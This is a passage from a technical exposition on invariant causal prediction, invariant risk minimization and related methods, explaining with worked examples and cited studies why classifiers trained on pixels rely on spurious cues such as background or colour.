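The slope on p₁ alone is (1 + 2a)/(2a² + 2a + 2), which is 1/2 in the first environment and 7/26 in the second. The slope on p₂ alone is (1 − 2a)/(2a² − 2a + 2), which is −1/2 in the first and −5/14 in the second. Both pixels together are enough to recover c and s exactly, and the best prediction is then (c + a·s)/(1 + a²). Rewriting this in terms of the pixels gives the coefficients in the table.

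Only the empty set passes, so ICP selects nothing. Yet the average of the two pixels cancels s and leaves exactly c, and the relation between c and y is the same in both environments. The subset {p₁, p₂} fails because the test evaluates the best prediction from the two pixels, which also uses s.

ICP would return nothing here even if the researcher could measure c and s directly, because nothing has disturbed the cause of y, as with environments A and C in the earlier example. To isolate the effect of mixing, let the variance of c also rise from 1 to 4 in the second environment. The variance of y then rises from 2 to 5, so the empty set fails. A researcher who measures c and s now gets the right answer, because {c} is the only subset that passes. But with only the pixels, the slope on p₁ alone falls from 0.50 to 0.26, the slope on p₂ alone goes from −0.50 to −0.42, and the coefficients in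 the regression on both change exactly as before. All four subsets fail, so ICP again returns nothing.

The feature that ICP misses, c, is useful when the environment changes. Ordinary regression fitted to the pooled data from the original two environments predicts y as about 0.36p₁ + 0.07p₂. Its average error variance there is 0.43, compared with 1 for c. But in a new environment with a = −1, the regression's error variance is 2.47, which is worse than always predicting zero, while the error variance for c is still 1.

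Dropping a pixel means setting its weight to zero. The example requires the two pixels to have equal weights, which no choice of subset can impose. Any method that only selects among the given pixels has this limitation, however good its test.

Arjovsky and colleagues call inputs of this kind "scrambled". They simulated data with ten core and ten spurious variables, and in half of their eight set-ups they mixed all twenty together before applying any method. ICP rejected most of the features, so it estimated the weights of the core variables badly, although it kept the weights of the spurious ones small. This agrees with the two-pixel example, but it is weak evidence about the effect of mixing, because they report that ICP tended to reject most features in general. In half of the set-ups, the amount of noise in the label also varied between environments, which violates an assumption of ICP.

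### Searching the subsets

A set of 150,528 features has 2^150,528 subsets, or about 10^45,313. Writing that number out would take 45,314 digits.

Peters and colleagues suggest testing the empty set first and stopping if it passes, or stopping as soon as the subsets that have passed share no feature. These rules save time only when the method ends up selecting no features. Otherwise, a researcher can limit the size of the subsets, but there are about 570 trillion ways to choose just three of the pixel values, and three values aren't enough to distinguish a cow from a camel.

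The other option is to screen the features first, as with the yeast genes, and search only among those that remain. Keeping 20 would leave about a million subsets, which is manageable. This works if the screening keeps all the true causes, as it may when only a few of many genes are causes. It doesn't work for pixels because an animal can appear anywhere in the picture, so no short list of pixels would cover every position.

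Gu and colleagues show that even a cleverer algorithm is very unlikely to avoid the search in general. Their version of the problem is an easy one, with two environments, linear relations, and no sampling error because every variance and covariance is known exactly. They prove that it is still NP-hard to decide whether any subset of the features has regression coefficients that are the same in both environments and not all zero. If a method could always decide this in a time that grows only as a power of the number of features, there would be a similarly fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

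The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a feature selection problem. In 3SAT, the goal is to find out whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all k clauses, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The three variables in a clause can take eight combinations of values, and seven of them satisfy the clause. Gu and colleagues make one feature for each satisfying combination in each clause, plus one extra, for a total of 7k + 1 features.

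In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated, and every regression coefficient is 1 for every subset. In the second, two features are correlated if they belong to the same clause or if they give the same variable opposite values. Gu and colleagues choose the numbers so that a subset keeps its coefficients at 1 only if it contains the extra feature, exactly one feature from each clause, and no contradictions. Such a subset is a solution to the 3SAT problem, so a fast way to find invariant subsets would also be a fast way to solve 3SAT.

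The problem stays hard even when at most one subset qualifies, when each feature is correlated with only a few others, and when an approximate answer would do. In the worst case, testing all the small subsets gives no information about whether a larger one will pass.

These results concern the hardest cases, and nobody has shown that photographs are among them. Gu and colleagues also describe an easy case. If the features in the true set are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, and the environments differ enough to expose the spurious features, a researcher can test each feature on its own and keep those whose slope never changes. This would take only 150,528 tests for a colour photograph, but the shortcut does not apply because pixels that show parts of the same animal are correlated.

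For less tidy cases, Gu and colleagues propose a regression that penalizes each feature according to how much predictions using it vary between environments. One setting controls how many combinations of features the method examines to set the penalties, and another controls how much it prioritizes stability over accuracy. This can make the search computationally feasible when the features have a simple enough structure. The method still only weights the features it is given, so someone has to supply meaningful ones.

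Pixels pose a more basic problem than the time needed to search their subsets. The two-pixel example has only four subsets, and checking all of them still finds nothing.

### Neighbouring pixels are nearly the same

Neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same colour, because most objects are much larger than a pixel. This makes it hard to separate their effects in a regression. If the correlation between two features is ρ, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be for uncorrelated features. With ρ = 0.99 that factor is about 50, so it takes about 50 times as many photographs to detect the same change in a coefficient between environments. With fewer photographs, wrong subsets are more likely to pass the test.

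When several subsets pass, their intersection shrinks. Suppose the label depends on the brightness of a flat area that covers 100 pixels, and each pixel is a slightly noisy reading of that brightness. With a moderate amount of data, each of the 100 pixels may pass on its own, and the intersection of these single-pixel subsets is empty. With a very large amount of data, the test may detect the noise in each reading, and then the single pixels fail.

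The defining sets that Heinze-Deml and colleagues used for their two measures of child mortality are a partial remedy. In the brightness example, the defining set is all 100 pixels together, so the method would show that at least one of them matters. This is a reasonable way to discover a patch, but the list of defining sets grows quickly in messier cases. In the fertility study, three subsets that passed the test produced seven defining sets.

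The regressions also need more photographs than features. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, and a linear regression on that many pixel values, about 3% of those in a 224 by 224 image, can generally fit the training labels perfectly. That leaves no errors to compare between environments, so the tests that Peters and colleagues propose don't work on subsets of that size or larger.

### Images that line up

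Some images, such as brain scans, come much closer to meeting the requirements. Researchers often use software to rotate and stretch each scan to match a standard template before comparing them, a step called registration. A given position then falls in roughly the same part of the brain for every patient. A disease can also affect one region and spare others, so the average brightness of a region is a plausible feature.

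Registration does not undo mixing, however, because a scan's brightness depends on the machine as well as the tissue. Suppose the label is y = t + N, where t is the true brightness of the tissue at some position, and hospital B's scanner adds 2 to every reading. The best prediction from the pixel p is p at hospital A and p − 2 at hospital B, so the pixel fails the test even though the scans line up perfectly. A researcher who knows about the shift can easily correct for it. Less obvious traces, like those Bender and colleagues found in their tissue images, are harder to remove.

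Cameras that stay in one place also produce aligned images. *Scene*, an online demonstration by Fast Forward Labs about classifying coyotes and raccoons, uses photographs from wildlife cameras and treats each camera as an environment. Within one camera the background changes only with the time of day, so a pixel might show the same rock in hundreds of pictures, but the pixel in that position at another camera shows something else. This is a problem for ICP because it compares cameras with one another, which requires a pixel to have the same meaning at each of them. A researcher could instead use different months at a single camera as the environments. Each pixel would then show the same part of the background in every environment, but the animals would still walk through different parts of the frame.

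These photographs are also a real example of environments that are too similar for ICP. Coyotes appear in 582 of 858 images (67.8%) at the first training camera and 512 of 753 (68.0%) at the second. The empty set of features therefore passes the test, and ICP would select no features even if it had perfect measurements of each animal's shape. At a third camera, which Fast Forward Labs kept for testing, coyotes appear in only 144 of 522 images (27.6%). Adding that camera to the training data would make the empty set fail.

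Grouping pixels into patches reduces some of these difficulties. Cutting a 224 by 224 image into squares of 16 by 16 gives 196 patches, and using the average colour of each patch removes much of the redundancy between neighbouring pixels. But there are still about 10^59 subsets of patches. A patch in a fixed position, like a pixel, may also show a bird in one photograph and water in the next, and patches along the bird's outline contain both bird and background.

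Superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, handle outlines better. Software draws them separately for each image, so their edges tend to follow the edges of objects. Many superpixels therefore lie entirely on the animal or entirely on the background.

Fast Forward Labs trained two classifiers, one with ERM and one with IRM, which looks for an invariant representation instead of an invariant subset of features. On the third camera, the ERM classifier got 36% right and the IRM classifier 79%, although always answering "raccoon" would have got 72%. To see what each classifier relied on, the team hid random combinations of superpixels in an image and fitted a regression to find which ones contributed most to the answer. In some images, the most important superpixels for the IRM classifier covered the coyote's body and those for the ERM classifier did not. But the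 team found no consistent pattern across all 2,133 images and could not tell whether the classifiers or the explanation method was at fault.

That analysis fits a separate regression for each image, so it doesn't have to match superpixels across images. ICP does, because each candidate needs its own column in the table. The twelfth superpixel might be a coyote's head in one image and part of a rock in the next, and a program would already have to recognize heads to put them all in one column.

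## Does the label cause the image or the image the label?

ICP looks for causes of the label, so it matters whether an image can cause its label. Researchers give opposite answers, mostly because they are thinking of different ways to make a dataset.

### Two ways to make a dataset

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, treat an object's class as a cause of its image. In their causal graph, the class influences both core features and style features, such as lighting, rotation, posture and image quality, and these features together produce the pixels. Outside influences can change the style features but not the core ones. Which features count as core depends on the context, and their example is whether a coloured elephant would still be an elephant.

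Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imaginary conversation between two students, Eric and Irma. Irma recalls a lecture in which Bernhard Schölkopf described recognizing handwritten digits as an anticausal problem, one where we predict a cause from its effect. The writer had a digit in mind before drawing it, so the digit caused the pixels. Eric disagrees, arguing that most image classifiers learn to predict labels that people assigned after looking at the pixels, so the image caused the label.

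Either can cause the other, depending on how the data were made. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen explain in a footnote that the image comes first if a person labels an existing picture. The class comes first if the label refers to the true object, for example when researchers ask people to photograph particular things. We usually can't tell from the image files alone how the data were made.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* offers a practical test, which is to ask whether editing the image before it was labeled could have changed the label. If a doctor draws an outline on a scan by eye, editing the scan could change the outline, so the image causes the label. Editing the scan would not change a pathology lab's result, so the image does not cause that label. Two sets of X-rays can therefore look identical but have opposite causal directions if radiologists labeled one set by reading the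 X-rays and the labels for the other came from biopsies.

### When the class comes first

If the class causes the image, the distribution of the core features given the class is stable across environments. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) instead tests whether the distribution of the class given the features is stable, and that distribution also depends on how common each class is.

Suppose a core feature appears in 90% of positive images and 10% of negative ones at every hospital. Hospital A has 500 positive and 500 negative images. The feature appears in 450 of the positives and 50 of the negatives, so an image with the feature is positive with probability 450/500 = 0.9. Hospital B has 100 positive and 900 negative images. The feature appears in 90 of each, so the probability is 90/180 = 0.5.

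The core feature fails the invariance test, even though the disease looks the same at both hospitals. Changing the class balance intervenes on the label, which ICP does not allow. Such changes are common. In the wildlife photographs described earlier, coyotes were much rarer at the third camera, so if a feature had the same 90% and 10% rates, the probability that a photograph with that feature showed a coyote would be 0.95 at the first two cameras and 0.77 at the third.

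The problem shrinks as the feature gets more reliable. If the feature appeared in 99% of positive images and 1% of negative ones, the probabilities at the two hospitals would be 0.99 and 0.92. A feature that appears in every positive image and no negative one passes the test regardless of class balance.

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, work out which kind of invariance suits which causal structure. They assume that some hidden factor links the label to the spurious features, and that only the distribution of this factor changes between environments. They show that there are then three families of causal graph, each with its own stable quantity:

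| Causal structure | Example | What stays the same for a good representation |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the image | Eye disease and photographs of the retina | Its distribution within each class |
| The inputs include causes and effects of the label | Predicting a disease from many medical tests | The distribution of the label given the representation |
| The inputs affect the label, and the hidden factor also affects the label directly | Whether readers find a product review helpful | Its overall distribution |

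The eye disease example comes from a screening system used at 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops all affected the photographs. The disease damages blood vessels in the same way at every clinic, so a method should compare patients with the disease across clinics, and separately compare patients without it. ICP's test fits the medical tests in the second row.

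When the label comes first, another way to deal with changes in class balance is to weight the images so that every environment has the same balance. At hospital B, each positive image would count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each negative one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. Among images with the feature, the positives would then have a total weight of 450 and the negatives 50, which restores the probability of 0.9.

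Wang and Veitch tested this on a toy problem in which the label produces two yes-or-no features. The core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while the spurious one agrees 80% to 95% of the time in the four training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The class balance also varies in training. They used invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for finding a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Without weighting, the classifier predicted a positive label only when both features were positive, and its accuracy in the test environment was 42.5%. With weighting, it used only the core feature and reached the best possible accuracy, 75%.

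They then reversed one arrow so that the core feature caused the label. This time plain IRM found the right rule, and the weighted version learned nothing useful because the weighting had broken a stable relation between the feature and the label. Without weighting, the probability of a positive label given a positive core feature is 0.75 in every environment. Weighting raises it to 0.875 where the feature is positive 10% of the time and lowers it to 0.5625 where the feature is positive 90% of the time. Researchers often balance classes routinely, so they may be changing the causal assumptions of their method without noticing.

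Comparing images within each class also has a weakness. If cows are mostly black-and-white in one country and mostly brown in another, a strict within-class test would reject coat pattern as a feature because its distribution differs between the countries, even though both patterns belong to cows. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly object that matching within classes fails if the mix of digits in a class changes between environments.

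### When the image comes first

When people label finished photographs and nearly everyone would give the same photograph the same label, the label is almost a fixed function of the pixels. Given all the pixels, the environment adds no information about the label, so the full set of pixels is invariant, however strongly grass correlates with cows.

This makes the test nearly useless, because ICP returns the intersection of the subsets that pass, and including the set of all pixels removes nothing from that intersection. Methods for finding an invariant representation have the same problem, because the unprocessed image is already one.

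Irma finds this encouraging because it may explain why ordinary training works so well. If one function gives the right label in every environment, it makes sense to look for a function with no training errors. Eric notes that finding the function that is right everywhere this way could take data from a great many environments.

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues describe invariant features as fully informative if the rest of the image tells us nothing more about the label once we know them, and partly informative if it still helps. In photographs labelled by people, an animal's shape is normally fully informative. But if the animal is blurred, the labellers may use the background, and then the shape is only partly informative.

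A comparison between environments can expose a spurious feature in the partly informative case, because the feature improves predictions by an amount that varies. In the fully informative case, it may have nothing to detect. Code shape as 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and background as 1 for grass and 0 for sand. Consider a classifier that answers "cow" whenever

shape + 0.8 × background ≥ 0.9.

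A cow on sand scores 1 and a camel on grass scores 0.8, so the classifier gets all four combinations right. It makes no errors in any environment with these backgrounds, so even infinitely many such environments would not reveal that it uses the background. But if a new country has lusher grass, with a value of 2, a camel on it scores 1.6 and the classifier calls it a cow.

For linear classifiers with fully informative features, Ahuja and colleagues prove that both ERM and IRM succeed if the features in new environments stay within the range seen in training. If the spurious features can fall outside that range, both methods can fail. If the core features can too, no method can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well but give different predictions outside its range.

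Their remedy is an information bottleneck, which favours the representation that carries the least information while still predicting the label well. Entropy measures this information in bits. If cows and camels are equally common and the background matches the animal 90% of the time, shape and background together have an entropy of 1.47 bits, while shape alone has 1 bit. Background alone also has 1 bit but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Shape alone is therefore the lowest-entropy representation that makes no errors. In practice, the method penalizes the variance of the network's output, which is easier to compute than entropy.

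The bottleneck can select a spurious feature when the core features are only partly informative about the label. Suppose the label depends on two core features and some noise, and a single spurious feature predicts the label better than the core features do. The spurious feature has less entropy and produces fewer training errors, so the bottleneck selects it, and only an invariance requirement can exclude it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with IRM.

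They tested the methods on two versions of a task with coloured digits, on wildlife camera images, and on a dataset based on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. In one version of the digit task, the digit fully determines the label. In the other, some labels are randomly wrong and the colour follows the wrong label, so the digit only partly predicts the label. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

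| Task | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully informative | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Digits, partly informative | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Wildlife cameras | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The theory fits the digit results well but the photograph results less well. On the wildlife images, IRM did better than ERM, although the theory gives it no advantage there, and adding the bottleneck to IRM did not help. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IRM with the bottleneck when nobody knows which case applies, but it isn't reliably safer. On a simulated task with fully informative features, its error rate was zero with three training environments but 43% with six, compared with 2% for ERM with the bottleneck.

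### Why ordinary training uses the cue anyway

Classifiers trained with ERM often use the background even when an animal's shape is enough to classify every photograph. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why this happens using deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, a simple linear rule on the core features is enough to determine the label, and the spurious feature takes only two values and sometimes disagrees with the label. The paper identifies two mechanisms that lead ERM to use the spurious feature anyway, which it calls geometric and statistical skews.

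The geometric one concerns the size of the weights. The margin of a training image is how far a linear classifier's score for it lies on the correct side of zero. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. When a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent slowly approaches the max-margin rule, which has the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1.

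Nagarajan and colleagues observed that larger training sets need larger weights, probably because they include more of the hard cases. For example, suppose shape scores are positive for cows and negative for camels, and background scores are +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The hardest to recognize of the many cows on grass has a shape score of 0.5, while the hardest of the few cows on sand has a shape score of 2. Camels follow the same pattern with both signs reversed.

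A rule that uses only shape needs a weight of 2, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. But a weight of 0.8 on shape and 0.6 on background also works:

hardest cow on grass: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1

hardest cow on sand: 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1

The combined size of these weights is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1, half that of the shape-only rule, so the max-margin rule uses the background. When a cow with a shape score of 0.5 later appears on sand, its total score is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it a camel, while the shape-only rule would have labeled it correctly.

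The statistical mechanism works even when the max-margin rule ignores the background, because training stops long before reaching that rule. Suppose shape is always +1 or −1 and the background matches it 90% of the time. At the start, all images have about the same loss, so they affect the weights about equally. The background weight grows by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for every 1 that the shape weight grows. Later steps correct this, but they are small because the loss is already small. The background's share of the score shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it means squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

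To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which every image appeared once with a matching cue and once with a conflicting one. They then duplicated the matching images until there were ten copies for each conflicting image. The duplicates don't change the max-margin rule, but networks trained with them relied more on the cue, both for digits and for small photographs of objects.

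Flexible models can also memorize the exceptions. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues simulated data with one feature that always gave the right label, a shortcut with larger values that was right 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. A linear model got all 1,000 training examples right, but fewer than 40% right on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and the noise to fit the rest. Something similar happened with the rare groups when Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds.

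The model had fewer weights than training examples, so excess capacity can't be the whole explanation. Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that also penalize overly large margins, which pushes all margins towards the same value. In their simulated setting, they prove that a linear rule with equal margins uses only the reliable feature. They report that these losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

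Another explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the digits between test images reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling the vehicles did not affect it.

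The networks that classify photographs do not behave like max-margin classifiers. On simulated data, Shah and colleagues found that networks learned a simple boundary with a small margin, even though a boundary using several features would have had a larger one. The max-margin argument therefore explains linear models better than it explains these networks. Simplicity can't explain everything either, since Nagarajan and colleagues found that models still relied on spurious features when the core features were just as easy to use.

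*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds dataset size to this account. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, counting both the model and the corrections it needs. A model that relies on a simple cue is shorter but needs more corrections, and their total length grows with the dataset.

Suppose a background model takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits of corrections per photograph. A shape model takes 2,100 bits, plus 0.1 per photograph. A third model, which also works out where each photograph was taken and uses the local correlations, takes 10,100 bits and needs no corrections. The background model gives the shortest description up to 5,000 photographs, the shape model from 5,000 to 80,000, and the third model beyond that. If the new environment has different local correlations, more data therefore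 helps at first and then hurts. The switch from the shape model to the third model happens only because shape only partly predicts the label in this example.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea on digits with a colour cue and small watermarks that differed between environments. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features closely matched the predicted ones, with a correlation of 0.976. The predictions depended partly on the networks themselves, because the team estimated each feature's complexity from how much data a network needed to learn it alone. The features were also planted and easy to separate, so it is uncertain whether ordinary photographs produce such clear switches.

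## Can a network learn the features and the invariance together?

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed IRM to get around the pixel problem. The network computes its own features from the pixels, and the same classifier must be the best one for those features in every environment.

In the earlier two-pixel example, ICP missed the core feature c. A network could find c by averaging the pixels if its training rewards stability.

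### One classifier for every environment

Write Φ for the representation and w for the classifier that turns its features into a prediction. IRM minimizes

Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), summed over the training environments e,

on the condition that, in each of these environments separately, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower expected loss than w.

The sum is the ordinary training loss if the environments supply equally many images, so the condition is the new part. Suppose the features are frozen and a team in each country retrains the classifier on its own photographs. The features satisfy the condition if the same classifier is best for every team. The background fails the condition because grass means an 80% chance of a cow in one country and a 90% chance in the other.

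For the usual loss functions, the condition means that the average label given the features is the same in every environment. IRM therefore allows labels to be noisier in some environments than in others, which ICP does not.

A representation that ignores the image can also satisfy the condition, just as the empty set can pass ICP's test. ICP then returns nothing, but IRM minimizes the loss among the representations that qualify. In the two-pixel example, the error variance is 1 using c and 2 ignoring both pixels, so IRM selects c over ignoring them.

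### From a condition to a penalty

The condition is hard to use directly because checking it means solving a separate training problem in every environment each time the features change. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived an approximation, IRMv1, which adds a penalty to the loss when w is not the best classifier in at least one environment.

If the penalty is the squared distance between w and each environment's best classifier, it grows as the network comes closer to removing a spurious feature. Suppose the representation contains a core feature and a spurious feature multiplied by a small number k, and w ignores the spurious one. If the best weight on the original spurious feature is 0.9, the best weight on the shrunken version is 0.9/k, which is 90 when k is 0.01 and 900 when k is 0.001. The penalty keeps growing as k shrinks, and drops suddenly only when k is exactly zero.

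The slope of the loss avoids this problem. If w is the best classifier in an environment, small changes to w don't reduce the loss there, so the slope of the loss with respect to w is zero. For squared error, the squared slope changes smoothly as k shrinks to zero.

There is still a loophole. Dividing all the features by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the slope 1,000 times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing w. This costs nothing, because the network can absorb any rescaling into Φ. They also prove that, for linear predictors, a single number is enough to check the condition, so they set w to 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself. The result is

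Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The first term is the loss in environment e. The second is large if multiplying all the network's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would noticeably reduce that loss. λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

Take a classifier that looks only at the background, and let its output be a score of +h for grass and −h for sand, which it converts into a probability of "cow" of 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) for grass. On the pooled photographs from the two countries, the background matches the animal 85% of the time, so ERM settles on h = 1.73, which gives a probability of 0.85. This is too confident for the first country and not confident enough for the second:

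slope in the first country: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = +0.087

slope in the second country: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087

The slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the classifier unchanged. IRMv1 squares them before adding, which gives a penalty of 0.015λ. If shape identifies the animal 75% of the time in both countries, a shape classifier with h = 1.10 has a slope of zero in each, so its penalty is zero. Its average loss is higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.42, but its total score is better once λ exceeds about 19.

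Other methods use the same signal in a different form. *Moment Alignment* (2025) shows that penalizing the variance of the slopes between environments is equivalent to the IRMv1 penalty when the average slope is zero, as it is here.

IRMv1 is easy to add to ordinary training but harder to optimize than it looks. With squared error and a linear predictor, each environment's condition defines an ellipsoid in weight space, and the acceptable predictors lie where the ellipsoids meet, including the one that always outputs zero. These points can be separate from one another, so the result can depend on where training starts.

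### The linear theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for "scrambled" data, in which every input mixes core and spurious variables. They assume that

Y = γ · Z₁ + ε

X = S(Z₁, Z₂),

where Z₁ holds the core variables, Z₂ the spurious ones, and S is a fixed linear mixture. The noise ε averages zero and is independent of Z₁, but Z₂ may be correlated with both. It must also be possible to recover Z₁ from X by a linear calculation. The theorem doesn't require normally distributed data, a causal graph or any particular kind of intervention.

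Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent features it computes. If there are more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and they differ from one another in enough ways, then any representation of rank r that satisfies the IRM condition in training also satisfies it in every other environment the theory allows. The requirement about differences is mild in a mathematical sense, since almost every choice of covariances meets it.

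The two-pixel example shows why the number matters. Its training environments had a = 1 and a = 3, where a is the strength of the label's influence on the spurious feature. The average of the pixels satisfies the condition in both, but so does this predictor:

−0.05p₁ − 0.41p₂

Its error variance is 1.73 in the first environment and 0.27 in the second. The average is exactly 1, the same as for c, so IRM does not favor either predictor. In a new environment with a = −1, the error variance of c is still 1, but the other predictor's is 5.3. Any third value of a in the training data would rule out the bad predictor. With d = 2 and r = 1, the formula requires more than three environments, so it somewhat overstates the number needed here.

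The theorem is impractical for images because, with 150,528 pixel values and 100 features, it requires about 152,000 environments. Photographs are also not linear mixtures of shape and background, because one object can hide another and moving an animal changes which pixels show it. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend the theorem to nonlinear representations but could not formulate a suitable condition on the environments. They observe that two environments were often enough in practice and leave open why.

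### Simulated data

They first tested IRMv1 on the scrambled and unscrambled simulations described earlier, half of which also had hidden common causes. They trained on only three environments, which differed in how noisy some of the variables were, and also used one of them to choose λ. After undoing any scrambling, they compared each method's weights for the variables with the correct weights.

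IRM had smaller errors than ICP and ERM in all eight set-ups, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) repeated the simulations in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* and gave figures for IRM. With no hidden causes and constant label noise, the average squared error on the core weights was 0.001 whether or not the data were scrambled. When the label noise varied between environments, the error was 0.005 without scrambling and 0.039 with it. IRM handles linear mixing well by this measure. The errors on the spurious weights are less informative, because in the scrambled set-ups they are 0.000 even for methods that got the core weights badly wrong.

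### Colored MNIST

To test IRM on pixels, Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from the handwritten digits in MNIST. They built each example in four steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label with probability 0.25.
3. Copy the final label to a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
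4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The digit's shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in both training and testing. Colour predicts it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The label noise is essential because without it, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour would add nothing.

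They trained small networks ten times with each method and got these average accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM relied on colour and did far worse than guessing when the correlation reversed. It must also have memorized some training images, because it got more than 85% of the training labels right, and no rule based on shape and colour can do that on average. IRM came within about six percentage points of the accuracy of the greyscale network, which was given no colour information. The researchers also measured how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. This frequency varied much less across environments for IRM than for ERM, although differences remained at extreme outputs,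 where there were few images.

This is good evidence that IRMv1 can find a stable feature in raw pixels with only two environments, a case the theorem doesn't cover. But the task is about as favourable as it could be. The only spurious feature is colour, which has two values and is easy to separate from shape. Only the strength of the colour correlation changes between environments, while the digits and the balance of labels stay the same. Photographs from two countries, by contrast, differ in many ways at once.

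Test accuracy can also make a classifier look more invariant than it is. If a network gives shape a weight of 1.1 and colour a weight of 1.0, shape determines every answer, and the network scores 75% in all three environments. It still uses colour, which affects its confidence and could change its answer if the colours were stronger.

The result also depends on careful tuning. Krueger and colleagues found that the penalty should become large only after about 100 passes through the training data. If it grows too early, the network has not yet learned any useful features, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to give every image the same output. If it grows too late, the network has memorized so many images that the losses and slopes are close to zero, and the penalty has little effect. They chose the timing by test accuracy, which is unavailable for an environment that has not been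 seen yet. On a benchmark version of Colored MNIST where the settings were chosen from training data alone, ERM and IRM both scored about 52%.

### Equalizing the losses

Krueger and colleagues replaced the slope with something simpler, the loss itself. Their method, V-REx, minimizes

Σ Rᵉ + β · (variance of Rᵉ across the training environments).

This looks like the stability score that Malarkkan and colleagues used to select features, but V-REx can detect a reversed correlation because it evaluates one shared classifier in every environment.

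The background classifier from the cow example has a loss of 0.51 in the first country and 0.34 in the second. The shape classifier has a loss of 0.56 in both. With a large β, V-REx selects the shape classifier even though its loss is higher in both countries.

The name REx, for risk extrapolation, comes from a second version, MM-REx, which minimizes the largest weighted combination of the losses. The weights add up to 1, but some may be negative, which extends the observed difference between environments to more extreme cases. Weights of 2 and −1 on the two countries give the background classifier a loss of 2 × 0.51 − 0.34 = 0.68, the same as in a country where the background matched the animal 70% of the time. Weights of 8 and −7 correspond to a match of 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, as in the test environment of Colored MNIST.

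With IRM's own settings, V-REx got 68.7% accuracy on Colored MNIST and MM-REx got 66.1%. Neither differs clearly from IRM's 66.9%, which varied by 2.5 points between runs. V-REx did better than IRM when the training environments also differed in which digits were common or in the shades of red and green, but it was still sensitive to its settings. In the versions where these differences were largest, between 2% and 24% of 340 random settings gave V-REx an accuracy above 50%, while none did for IRM.

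Equal losses are the wrong goal when Y is inherently harder to predict in one environment than in another. In the earlier example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. If only the noise in Y grows, from a variance of 1 to 2, predicting Y from X₁ has an error variance of 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. Using X₂ itself as the prediction has an error variance of 1 in both, so V-REx with a large β predicts from the effect rather than the cause. IRM keeps X₁ because the best multiplier for it is still 1 in both environments. In the scrambled simulations with varying label noise and no hidden causes, the error on the core weights was 7.8 for REx and 0.04 for IRM.

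### Reversing the condition

IRM keeps the average label for a given output constant across environments. MRI, which Huh and Baidya introduced in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), instead keeps the average output for a given label constant. Its practical version requires the average of output times label to be the same in every training environment.

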